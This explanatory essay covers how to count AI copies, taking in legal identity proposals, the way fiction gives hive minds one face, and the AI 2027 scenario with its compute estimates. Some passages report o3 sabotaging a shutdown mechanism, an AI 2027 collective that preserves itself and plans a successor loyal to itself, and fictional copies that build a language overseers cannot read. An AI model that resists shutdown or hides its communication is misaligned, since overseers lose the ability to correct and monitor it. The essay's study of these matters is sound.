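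Some behaviour outside questionnaires does seem to depend on what a model takes itself to be. *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction said to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. They may have been more willing to stop when other copies existed, or may just have reacted to the more dramatic wording.

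### Why the law has to count

Courts will have to decide who is responsible for what AIs do, whether or not philosophers agree. *How to Count AIs*, by legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, sets its example of the seventeen copies in 2030. A householder lets Claude fix a slow internet connection, and Claude's copies work with a GPT service, some cheap Qwen agents, the household's Alexa and an outside company that maps networks. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive and say the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection.

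The law first has to connect an AI's act to a human, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call "thin" identity. They argue that this is not enough, because AI agents make many decisions that no human sees. When a shop worker commits a murder that the employer could not have foreseen, the law punishes the worker. To influence AIs in the same way, the law needs "thick" identity, which sorts them into lasting units with consistent goals.

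A thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why goals matter when deciding whom to punish. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one will deter neither, and the law should treat them as a single offender. The same problem applies to copies of Claude. If they all share a goal, they lose little when one is shut down. In Hao and Ho's study, models that identified with a goal accepted shutdown 95% of the time when an identical deployment would carry on.

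The proposed remedy is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AIs run and humans own. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to register publicly, which would provide thin identity. Each official action would need the company's digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other AIs limited permission to use it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect thick identity to develop by itself. An AI that manages a company's money and computing power has reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and companies that choose badly will tend to run out of resources. If the connection to the contractor's network was approved with a company's certificate, a court could fine that company without deciding whether the copies were one AI or many.

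The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would be useful mostly for crime. Such companies could also register wherever the rules were weakest. *How to Count AIs* replies that governments could deny AIs access to American markets or computing power unless they use registered A-corps. This could work for AIs that trade openly or rent large data centres. It would do much less about an AI that a criminal runs on privately owned computers, which may be the kind a court most needs to identify.

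### What the stories assume

The main works of fiction usually assume an answer without arguing for it. *Her* treats Samantha as one self in all her conversations, *Black Mirror* treats each running copy as a separate person, and *Pantheon* treats every copy of Chanda as Chanda because they share his character. In *Diaspora*, clones begin as equal continuations of one person and gradually become different people, which is close to Parfit's view. In *Ancillary Justice*, the number of selves depends on whether the ship's bodies can communicate. *Star Trek* treats the Borg Collective as the individual and the drones as its parts. *Mass Effect* largely treats geth who agree as one group, so the heretics become a separate group once they reach a different conclusion.

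## Why do stories about many minds give them a single face?

The Borg, the geth and the hive mind in the television series *Pluribus* have thousands to billions of members, yet the main characters talk mostly to one member of each. Writers who have explained this choice mostly give practical reasons. A hero needs somebody to talk to, and a collective without a leader is hard to persuade or trick. Novelists have more freedom because they don't need actors, but they seldom use it.

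### How the Borg got a Queen

In their first episode, the Borg drones ignore anyone who poses no threat, so the *Enterprise* crew can walk around their ship unharmed. This is eerie, but it gives the crew nobody to argue with. In 1990 the writers partly solved this by turning Captain Picard into Locutus, whose name comes from the Latin for speaking.

The Borg Queen first appeared six years later, in the film *Star Trek: First Contact*. Its writers, Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore, defended her on the DVD commentary as dramatically necessary. They had first written the film with only drones, then found that the main characters needed someone to interact with.

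In an oral history quoted in SlashFilm's *Star Trek's Writers Didn't Invent The Borg Queen*, Braga recalled an executive complaining that the Borg were boring zombies and needed a voice. He thought it was Jonathan Dolgen, who ran Paramount and loved *Star Trek*. The writers thought of a bee colony and gave the Borg a queen, which Braga calls "probably the best invention we could have possibly come up with". By Braga's account, Dolgen asked only for a voice, although the article's headline credits a Paramount executive with inventing the queen.

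A real queen bee lays eggs and does not direct the workers, so she is a poor model for a ruler. *Star Trek: First Contact* leaves the Borg Queen's position unclear. She calls herself "the one who is many", which could mean that she is the whole Collective in one body. In later episodes of *Star Trek: Voyager*, she plainly gives orders and once overrules the Collective.

The Queen made a new kind of plot possible, in which she tries to seduce the android Data, who plays along and then makes her torpedoes miss. For this to work, the audience had to find her attractive. The script described her only as "hauntingly beautiful", according to SlashFilm's *Creating Star Trek's Borg Queen Was A Unique Challenge Behind The Scenes*, and the makeup gave her mechanical body a lovely face. But in SlashFilm's view, having a leader who could negotiate made the Borg less frightening.

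The M0vie Blog (2017) points out that *The Next Generation* had individual Borg too, such as Locutus and Hugh, but kept the Collective uniform so viewers could judge the exceptions against it. According to the blog, *Voyager* lost that contrast. *Voyager* also used the Borg in 23 episodes, compared with six of *The Next Generation*, not counting those where the only Borg is Seven of Nine, a former drone who joins the crew. A faceless enemy is probably much harder to keep interesting for 23 episodes than for six. By the last season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2023), the Queen has consumed many of her remaining drones to stay alive, and little is left of the Collective apart from her.

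### Legion and the end of the geth consensus

Players of the first *Mass Effect* mostly shoot at geth. In the second game they can talk to Legion, who explains what the geth want and why some of them attacked. Legion says "we" and reports how its programs have voted, but it also has a secret that makes it interesting as a crewmate. It has patched a hole in its body with a piece of Commander Shepard's old armour, and when Shepard asks why it used the armour, Legion hesitates and says it has no data.

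If Legion dies in *Mass Effect 2*, another geth program takes over as spokesman in the third game, so the player always has one geth to deal with.

In the third game, the geth accept an upgrade from the Reapers. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, it makes their thinking more "organic", which the geth find beautiful. If the player sides with the geth or makes peace between them and the quarians, the geth keep the upgrade and become individuals. Legion gives its life to spread the new code and says "I" in its last moments. If the player sides with the quarians instead, all the geth die.

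All of these outcomes change the geth. The writers had set out to avoid a human-like AI, yet in the happiest ending every geth gets a mind of its own. *Star Trek* had similarly treated it as progress when Hugh first said "I".

### One woman for seven billion people

In Vince Gilligan's *Pluribus* (Apple TV, from November 2025), a signal from space contains the recipe for a strand of RNA that links nearly everyone on Earth telepathically. Carol Sturka, an unhappy writer of romantic fantasy novels, is one of thirteen people immune to it. The hive mind, which the show's writers call the Others, is gentle and wants her to join. It sends her a woman named Zosia. According to Gizmodo, it chose Zosia because she looks like a female version of the swashbuckling hero of Carol's books.

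Most of what Carol learns about the Others, and nearly everything she comes to feel for them, involves Zosia, though other members also speak for the hive mind. One addresses Carol through her television, and Jeff Hiller earned an Emmy nomination for playing another, though he is on screen for only seven minutes in total (Eddy, 2026, *Jeff Hiller on the Wild Experience*).

Karolina Wydra, who plays her, describes the difficulties of the role in Nerdist's *PLURIBUS Star Karolina Wydra On the Challenge of Playing a Hive Mind*. The Others feel no fear or anger, so Wydra had to stay calm while Rhea Seehorn, as Carol, raged at her. She prepared by meditating and partly modeled the part on a patient mother with an upset child. When she was visibly nervous on her first day on set, Gilligan reminded her that the Others were very relaxed. Although she was playing billions of people, she had to work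 out how one body would behave opposite one other person.

In the eighth episode, Carol insists that Zosia say "I" instead of "we", and Zosia agrees. This means less than it does for Hugh or Legion, because the hive itself hasn't changed. Carol wants one person to love, and the Others oblige her. Johnston's *Is Pluribus Actually About AI?* describes how Carol then asks about Zosia's favourite food. Zosia says mango ice cream and starts to recall a scene from her life before the hive, but breaks off because the Others have learned that Manousos, another immune person, is on his way. Johnston argues that Zosia was never reminiscing, since the hive can retrieve anyone's memories in the same way.

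In the finale, Carol discovers that the Others have taken her frozen eggs and found a way to absorb her without her consent. This ends her relationship with Zosia, as Begeek's *Pluribus saison 2 démarre son tournage, mais le retour pourrait attendre 2028* (2026) recounts. Zosia is no more responsible for the plan than anyone else in the hive, but she is the one Carol trusted. Viewers have watched Zosia for most of the season and can easily make the same mistake of treating her as a separate person. *Pluribus* relies on this habit and is also partly about it.

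### What Gilligan says about AI

Many viewers have taken the Others for a portrait of chatbots because they know almost everything, try to please and speak with one voice. Gilligan said in a November 2025 interview (Esquire Singapore, *Vince Gilligan Talks About His Four-Season Plan for Pluribus*, 2026) that he had the idea nearly ten years earlier, before ChatGPT, and was not thinking about AI. When ChatGPT appeared he was "basically appalled", but he probably did notice that the show might resonate with it. He dislikes AI and sees it as a trick that pieces together other people's work. He also regrets having told audiences what *Breaking Bad* meant and would rather let them decide for themselves. He told Polygon, in a remark Johnston quotes, "more power to anyone" who sees AI in the series.

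Gilligan told Sepinwall (2026), in *The View over Vince Gilligan’s Shoulder*, that during lunch breaks on *Better Call Saul* he began to wonder what it would be like if everybody were suddenly, supernaturally nice to him. He needed a reason for a whole world to behave that way, and settled on a hive mind. "I backed into it," he said. *Pluribus* therefore began with how other people treat one person, and the crowd came later, whereas the Borg were a crowd for seven years before they got a Queen.

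More recent news has not changed this account. Esquire Singapore's *Was Pluribus About AI?* (2026) reports that Seehorn said in August 2026 that she had not thought about AI while making the show and was surprised when journalists raised it. She now sees the likeness. Other interviewers had asked her about Covid and depression. *We Finally Have Some Concrete 'Pluribus' Season 2 Updates* (Lussier, 2026) reports that by September, Gilligan and his writers had plotted the whole second season and written two scripts. Filming began on 1 November. Begeek calculates that the new episodes could arrive in August 2028 if editing and effects take as long as they did for the first season. The same article compares the hive to a disturbing version of AI, but that is the journalist's interpretation, not an announcement about the plot.

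Because Gilligan has denied that he intended the likeness to AI, *Pluribus* is not evidence that television writers are responding to real AI by imagining it as plural. The likeness still exists, and some viewers may find it useful.

### Someone to talk to, someone to beat

Most scenes in film and television consist of people who want different things and talk about it. A drone that ignores the hero cannot take part in such a scene, and a chorus that answers in unison soon becomes tiresome. A single speaker solves the problem and is cheap to film because the production needs only one actor.

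It is also easier to care about one person. The book *The Computers of Star Trek* suggests that viewers found it much easier to focus on a villain than on a hive mind that weighs the input of all its members. Osawa and colleagues made a similar guess about fictional AIs that act as groups. Neither tested the idea on audiences, and the early Borg are some evidence against it, because they became famous without a Queen. But in their most celebrated story they take Picard, which gave viewers a face they already knew.

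The plot is another reason. Carol would find it almost impossible to oppose seven billion people who agree on everything. Gilligan told Esquire Singapore that a character in that position needs "a few more tools in her toolbox", and he gave her two. The Others love her, so they won't simply get rid of her, and her anger hurts them. Data can defeat the Queen because she wants something from him, and Shepard can win over the geth because Legion will listen.

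These needs do not all depend on cameras and actors, so comparing different media can help to separate them.

### Do novels and games do it differently?

In prose, a narrator can be in twenty places in one paragraph. The ship in *Ancillary Justice* can say "I" while it watches a street, guards a door and sings, and the reader accepts that one mind is doing all three because the pronoun stays the same and the reader sees no separate faces. A film of the same paragraph would have to cut between twenty actors, and most viewers would assume they were twenty people until the film explained that they shared a mind.

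Actors and cameras can't be the whole explanation, because plural minds are uncommon in novels too. Most of the fictional AIs that Osawa and colleagues collected came from novels, and the human-like ones almost never acted as a group. Even Leckie cut her narrator down to one body for much of the book to keep it manageable. Egan copies Paolo Venetti a thousand times in *Diaspora* and then follows the one who wakes at Vega. Readers of prose still want somebody to follow, and a plot still has to happen to someone.

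Unlike novels and films, games can let the audience control a group. In the strategy game *StarCraft* (1998), one player directs dozens of the insect-like zerg at once, losing some and hatching more, and soon stops thinking of them as individuals. Yet the writers still wanted a person for the conversations between battles, so the story turns to Sarah Kerrigan, a human soldier whom the zerg capture and transform, and who eventually becomes their queen.

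*Mass Effect 3* lets the player walk through the geth's shared network and see the start of their war from their side, with Legion as guide. Games can also change a character to suit each player's history. Kotaku Australia reports that D. C. Douglas, Legion's actor, recorded three branches of dialogue for the game to match what had happened between Legion and the player. The game thus has several Legions with different pasts, but a player meets only one at a time. Each extra branch also adds lines to write and record, which is a reason not to give many geth a voice.

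### Which plural features reach the audience

The works in this reference are exceptions to the one-mind convention, but their writers had to meet the same needs as other writers. They mostly kept the plural features that a scene's outcome can depend on.

| Work | Plural feature | What it does for the scene |
|---|---|---|
| *Star Trek* | Every drone learns from one drone's death | A weapon that has just worked stops working |
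| *Mass Effect 2* | Legion's programs vote | A near tie leaves the decision to the player |
| *Pluribus* | The Others share what any one of them feels | Carol shouts at one woman and millions of people die |
| *Pluribus* | The Others share what any one of them knows | News of Manousos interrupts a tender moment |

Stories about many minds tend to keep off screen whatever would take up time without affecting the hero. *Her* reveals that Samantha is having 8,316 other conversations but never plays one of them. *Mass Effect 2* gives the count of Legion's vote but not the arguments on either side. When the Others show how well they work together, they are often doing something for Carol, such as refilling an empty supermarket within hours because she wants to do her own shopping.

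A single face may still be an accurate way to show a real AI. A company that trains one default character into its model's weights deliberately gives every user the same personality to talk to, however many instances are running. A film in which each instance had its own voice and temperament would misrepresent such a product. Zosia resembles the product in one respect, since the Others chose her to appeal to the person she serves. But she can tell Carol what Manousos is doing because she shares a mind with everyone who can see him, while a chatbot with the same friendly manner in every conversation has no access in one to what it is saying in the others.

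## How far can stories inform beliefs about AI?

The Borg have a Queen because the heroes of a film needed a character to talk to. She is therefore poor evidence about how a real collective of machines would be organised, though viewers who have seen her may find it hard to imagine one without a leader. Much of what fiction shows about plural minds is poor evidence for the same reason: it was shaped by what the story needed. But some writers have tried to work out what many copies of an AI would do, and a few have published their calculations.

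### The case against fictional evidence

The best-known argument against learning from such stories is *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treated these stories as precedents, as if the events had happened on another planet, even though they did not think the stories were true.

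His basic objection is that authors choose events for effect, so novels are not a representative sample of possible futures. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more likely than a war against robots that human heroes win, but it would be dull to watch.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If screenwriters would invent frightening hive minds whether or not networked machines are dangerous, neither the Borg nor ten more hives like it should change anyone's estimate of the danger.

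Stories would be unreliable forecasts even if authors had no taste for drama, because an author has to choose one version of each detail instead of giving probabilities for several. Yudkowsky parodies a story that keeps the probabilities, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Each specific choice makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. If a plot has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

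Stories also affect which possibilities people consider. Yudkowsky calls the plot of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it would take 100 bits to pick out one from about 10³⁰, and the first 98 would leave only four. Somebody who starts by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules has skipped almost all of this narrowing and never considers the other possibilities.

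The Borg are one of his own examples. A viewer sees a few of them, forms a category, and then expects anyone with a computer connected to their brain to be cold and walk heavily. The viewer does not ask how anybody could know that computer-assisted telepathy makes people less kind.

Yudkowsky once made a similar mistake. Somebody cited a character from Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would not add much intelligence. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He does give Vinge's choice some weight as a clue to what a thoughtful author expected, but the weight is usually small. If a reader gives a claim a 10% chance, and thinks Vinge was one and a half times as likely to write the character this way if the claim is true as if it is false,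 the reader should raise the estimate to about 14%.

### What a story can contribute

A story can show that something is conceivable even if it isn't a representative sample. *Diaspora*, for example, is a coherent counterexample to the assumption that an AI must be a single individual. But conceivable things aren't always feasible. Viewers of "White Christmas" can easily follow the idea of a digital copy experiencing a thousand years per minute, a speed no conventional computer could reach.

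Stories also supply concepts. Chalmers used *Severance*, and Beckmann and Butlin used *Pantheon*, to explain ways of counting AIs. Readers who know these series understand the question sooner than they would from an invented case. But a borrowed concept can bring assumptions with it. Someone who calls a team of sub-agents a hive mind may assume that the sub-agents share thoughts, when they only send each other messages.

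Stories are most useful for working out consequences. A reader can check whether the consequences follow from the premise, even if the premise is invented. In "Lena", Acevedo's users can search for the best opening lie only because every copy wakes in the same state, and that reasoning holds whether or not anyone ever scans a brain. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) quotes the writer Frederik Pohl, who paraphrased Asimov as saying that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam".

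### Turning stories into experiments

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon want to test such predictions on people. In "science fiction science", researchers simulate a technology that does not exist yet, assign volunteers at random to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. They want to start early because by the time a technology's effects are clear, habits and laws have formed around it and made it harder to change.

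Their main example is their own research on self-driving cars, much of it done before anyone could ride in one without a driver. One experiment collected over 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other studies found that as citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that put the passengers first. In other research, people cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

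A researcher could test whether Theodore's reaction in *Her* is typical. Volunteers would talk to a companion chatbot for a month, and then a randomly chosen half would learn how many other people the same model was talking to. If their attachment fell compared with the other half's, that would suggest his reaction is typical. The experiment could not show whether an AI will ever be aware of all its conversations, because that depends on how the AI is engineered.

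Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the method's results can't yet be checked against the real world, and may never be if the technology fails to arrive. They also acknowledge that people predict their own feelings badly, even in familiar situations. The method therefore suits technologies that are close enough for volunteers to imagine properly. These now include most of what chatbots do in *Her*, but not the wandering clones of *Diaspora*.

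### The copies in *AI 2027*

Some stories are meant to inform. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

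Kokotajlo had some earlier success at forecasting. In August 2021 he published a shorter scenario that got many things wrong but predicted, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would reason step by step in writing and that the United States would restrict chip exports. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years, though Alexander is Kokotajlo's colleague.

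The plot follows an invented company called OpenBrain, and it advances as the company runs more and faster copies of its models.

| Month in 2027 | Copies | Speed compared with a human | Effect on the pace of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200,000 of Agent-3 | 30 times | 4 times faster |
| June | 250,000 of Agent-3 | Not stated | 10 times faster |
| September | 300,000 of Agent-4 | 50 times | 50 times faster |

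The March copies do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, yet research becomes only four times as fast. The copies have to wait for experiments, and each extra programmer adds less than the one before. OpenBrain must also divide its chips between running the copies and running their experiments, which in June use 6% and 25% of its computing power.

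By then the copies form a company within the company, with their own managers and departments. After Agent-4 arrives, the human staff start to say "Agent-4 thinks that", meaning the whole collective. A single copy does not mind being shut down, because copies are shut down all day as part of the work, but the collective tries to preserve itself, as firms do. Its goals also differ from OpenBrain's, and it plans to design a successor loyal to the collective. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down and humans stay in control.

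The scenario in *AI 2027* has far more than ten details, so the chance of all of them coming true is tiny. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, where he agrees that many of the specifics were improbable but says the authors tried to make the most important points the most likely. Any real future will also contain details that nobody would have bet on. *AI 2027* addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about probabilities by giving estimates in boxes beside the story. According to one box, the central stretch of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. To a reader who skips the boxes, everything in the story seems equally certain.

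### How the authors have revised their forecasts

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most fiction because it dates its events. Its authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median forecasts, the dates by which they gave the events a 50% chance, were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for AI that can do all of a company's programming another year and a half later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

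The next revisions instead pointed to faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect that, unless developers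 deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring AI systems that a company would choose over the best team of human researchers.

Forecasts that change this much in eighteen months should have wide margins of error, but readers can at least see why they changed. The revisions also concern only the pace of events. Even if progress matched the scenario to the month, copies of a model would be no more likely to conspire against their makers, because that depends on how training shapes the model's goals.

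### A billion copies with one voice

The copies in *AI 2027* remain a workforce, even if the staff talk about them as if they were a single AI. In "One: a story", a short piece on the forum LessWrong, the copies become a single mind that narrates its own history. Its billion sub-agents were copied from one model, though many have since specialised. They send reports to a central hub, which works out what each should have done better and sends back changes to their weights. While learning to cooperate, the copies develop a private language that humans can't read. Other copies improve the language and the network, and the narrator's sense of self comes out of this constant monitoring.

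In the story, the private language takes up so much bandwidth that the central part of the mind has to stay in one data centre. There are backups all over the world, but without the centre the narrator would be like a sleepwalker. Other AIs fill the few other data centres that are large enough, and the narrator seldom talks to them because the links are slow. This fits Leckie's suggestion that a good enough connection could turn many brains into one, and adds a practical limit on how far such a mind could spread.

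The narrator improves by distillation. When several sub-agents have solved a task together, it trains one sub-agent to produce the same result alone. At one stage this training gave too much weight to the copies with the most eventful experiences, and the whole mind grew fonder of risk, although no copy wanted that. The story works out this consequence well, because biased selection of training data can change a model whatever the individual examples are like.

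The weakest step in the story is the assertion that a single self emerges. A billion copies could exchange reports and updates in just this way and still be no more a single mind than a well-run company is. Because the narrator says "I" from early on, a reader may accept the assertion without noticing.

Both stories include costs and a division of labour, which film and television mostly leave out. The characters in *Her* never discuss how many chips Samantha needs, and the thousand simulations in "Hang the DJ" all do the same job. Novels sometimes do better. In *Permutation City*, for example, Copies have to pay for computing time.

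### How many copies can run at once?

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how many copies a company could run:

*N* = (*F* × *u*) / (2 × *P* × *r*)

*F* is the number of operations per second the chips can do, and *u* is the share of *F* they achieve in practice. *P* is the number of active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for each token, and *r* is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. The 2 is there because each active parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026).

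Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, gives Nvidia's H100 chip 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them provide an *F* of 10²⁰. If *u* is 0.3, *P* is 10¹¹ and *r* is 100, the result is:

*N* = (10²⁰ × 0.3) / (2 × 10¹¹ × 100) = 1.5 million copies

In practice, memory usually lowers this number in two ways. Every copy's key-value cache has to fit on the chips, and for each new token the chips have to read the weights and all the caches again. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in servers of eight, and each server holds one set of weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 100 GB of the server's 640 GB, which leaves 540 GB for caches. The eight chips can together read about 29,000 GB per second, or 288 GB in the hundredth of a second available for each token. Reading the weights uses 100 GB of that, so 188 GB remains for the caches. If the caches are as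 large as those of Llama 3 70B, the limits are:

| What sets the limit | Copies with 10,000 tokens of context | Copies with 128,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, by the formula | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Fitting the caches in memory | About 2 million | 150,000 |
| Reading the weights and caches in time | 710,000 | 50,000 |

The lowest figure in each column is the real limit. Memory halves the number of copies with short contexts and cuts it to a thirtieth with long ones. Even these figures are too high, because Epoch AI found that real systems reach only about 30% of the chips' stated reading speed. At that rate, one server could not produce 100 tokens per second for even a single copy, so the company would have to accept slower copies or spread each set of weights over more chips.

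Better designs can recover much of the loss. With caches as compact as those of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a context of 128,000 tokens would take only about 0.1 GB, and arithmetic would become the limit again. Many services also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead, so the large model can check them all in one pass. Long contexts still reduce output, however. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the newest in wide use at the end of 2025, could together produce 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Part of that difference comes from processing the longer input.

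The formula can also be used on *AI 2027* itself. For early 2027, Dean projects 300,000 copies of a model with 10¹³ parameters, each producing 230 tokens per second on the equivalent of 400,000 H100s. Dean assumes that the model uses 4-bit numbers, which new chips can process about four times as fast as 16-bit ones, so *F* is 1.6 × 10²¹. With *u* at 0.3, *N* is about 104,000. To run all 300,000 copies, the chips would have to work at 86% of their maximum speed, which is hardly realistic. Dean based the calculation on the chips' memory, which is normally a tighter limit than arithmetic, but here arithmetic is tighter. By the end of 2027, the projected model is only a fifth as large, and running 600,000 copies would take a plausible 26% of maximum speed. The scenario therefore probably has about three times too many copies early on. Correcting this might delay the plot but would not ruin it,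 because the research is limited more by experiments than by the number of copies.

### A test for any story

Most stories contain no arithmetic for readers to check, but readers can ask whether the author derived a feature from how the system works or included it because the plot needed it. One way to tell is to imagine an engineer who knows the hardware and the training but not the plot. That engineer would expect Acevedo's copies to wake up in the same state every time and 200,000 programmers to run short of chips for their experiments, but would have no reason to expect a Borg Queen.

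Some features of a story come from both an argument and the needs of the plot. *AI 2027* bases Agent-4's disloyalty on the argument that training rewards a model for seeming honest in cases where nobody can check. But disloyalty also gives the scenario its villain, so it would be tempting to include even if the argument were weak. In such cases it is best to judge the argument apart from the story.

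A detail invented only for the plot can still turn out to be true. In *Her*, Jonze presumably gave Samantha thousands of other conversations because the number would hurt Theodore, and chatbot services now handle far more than that at once.
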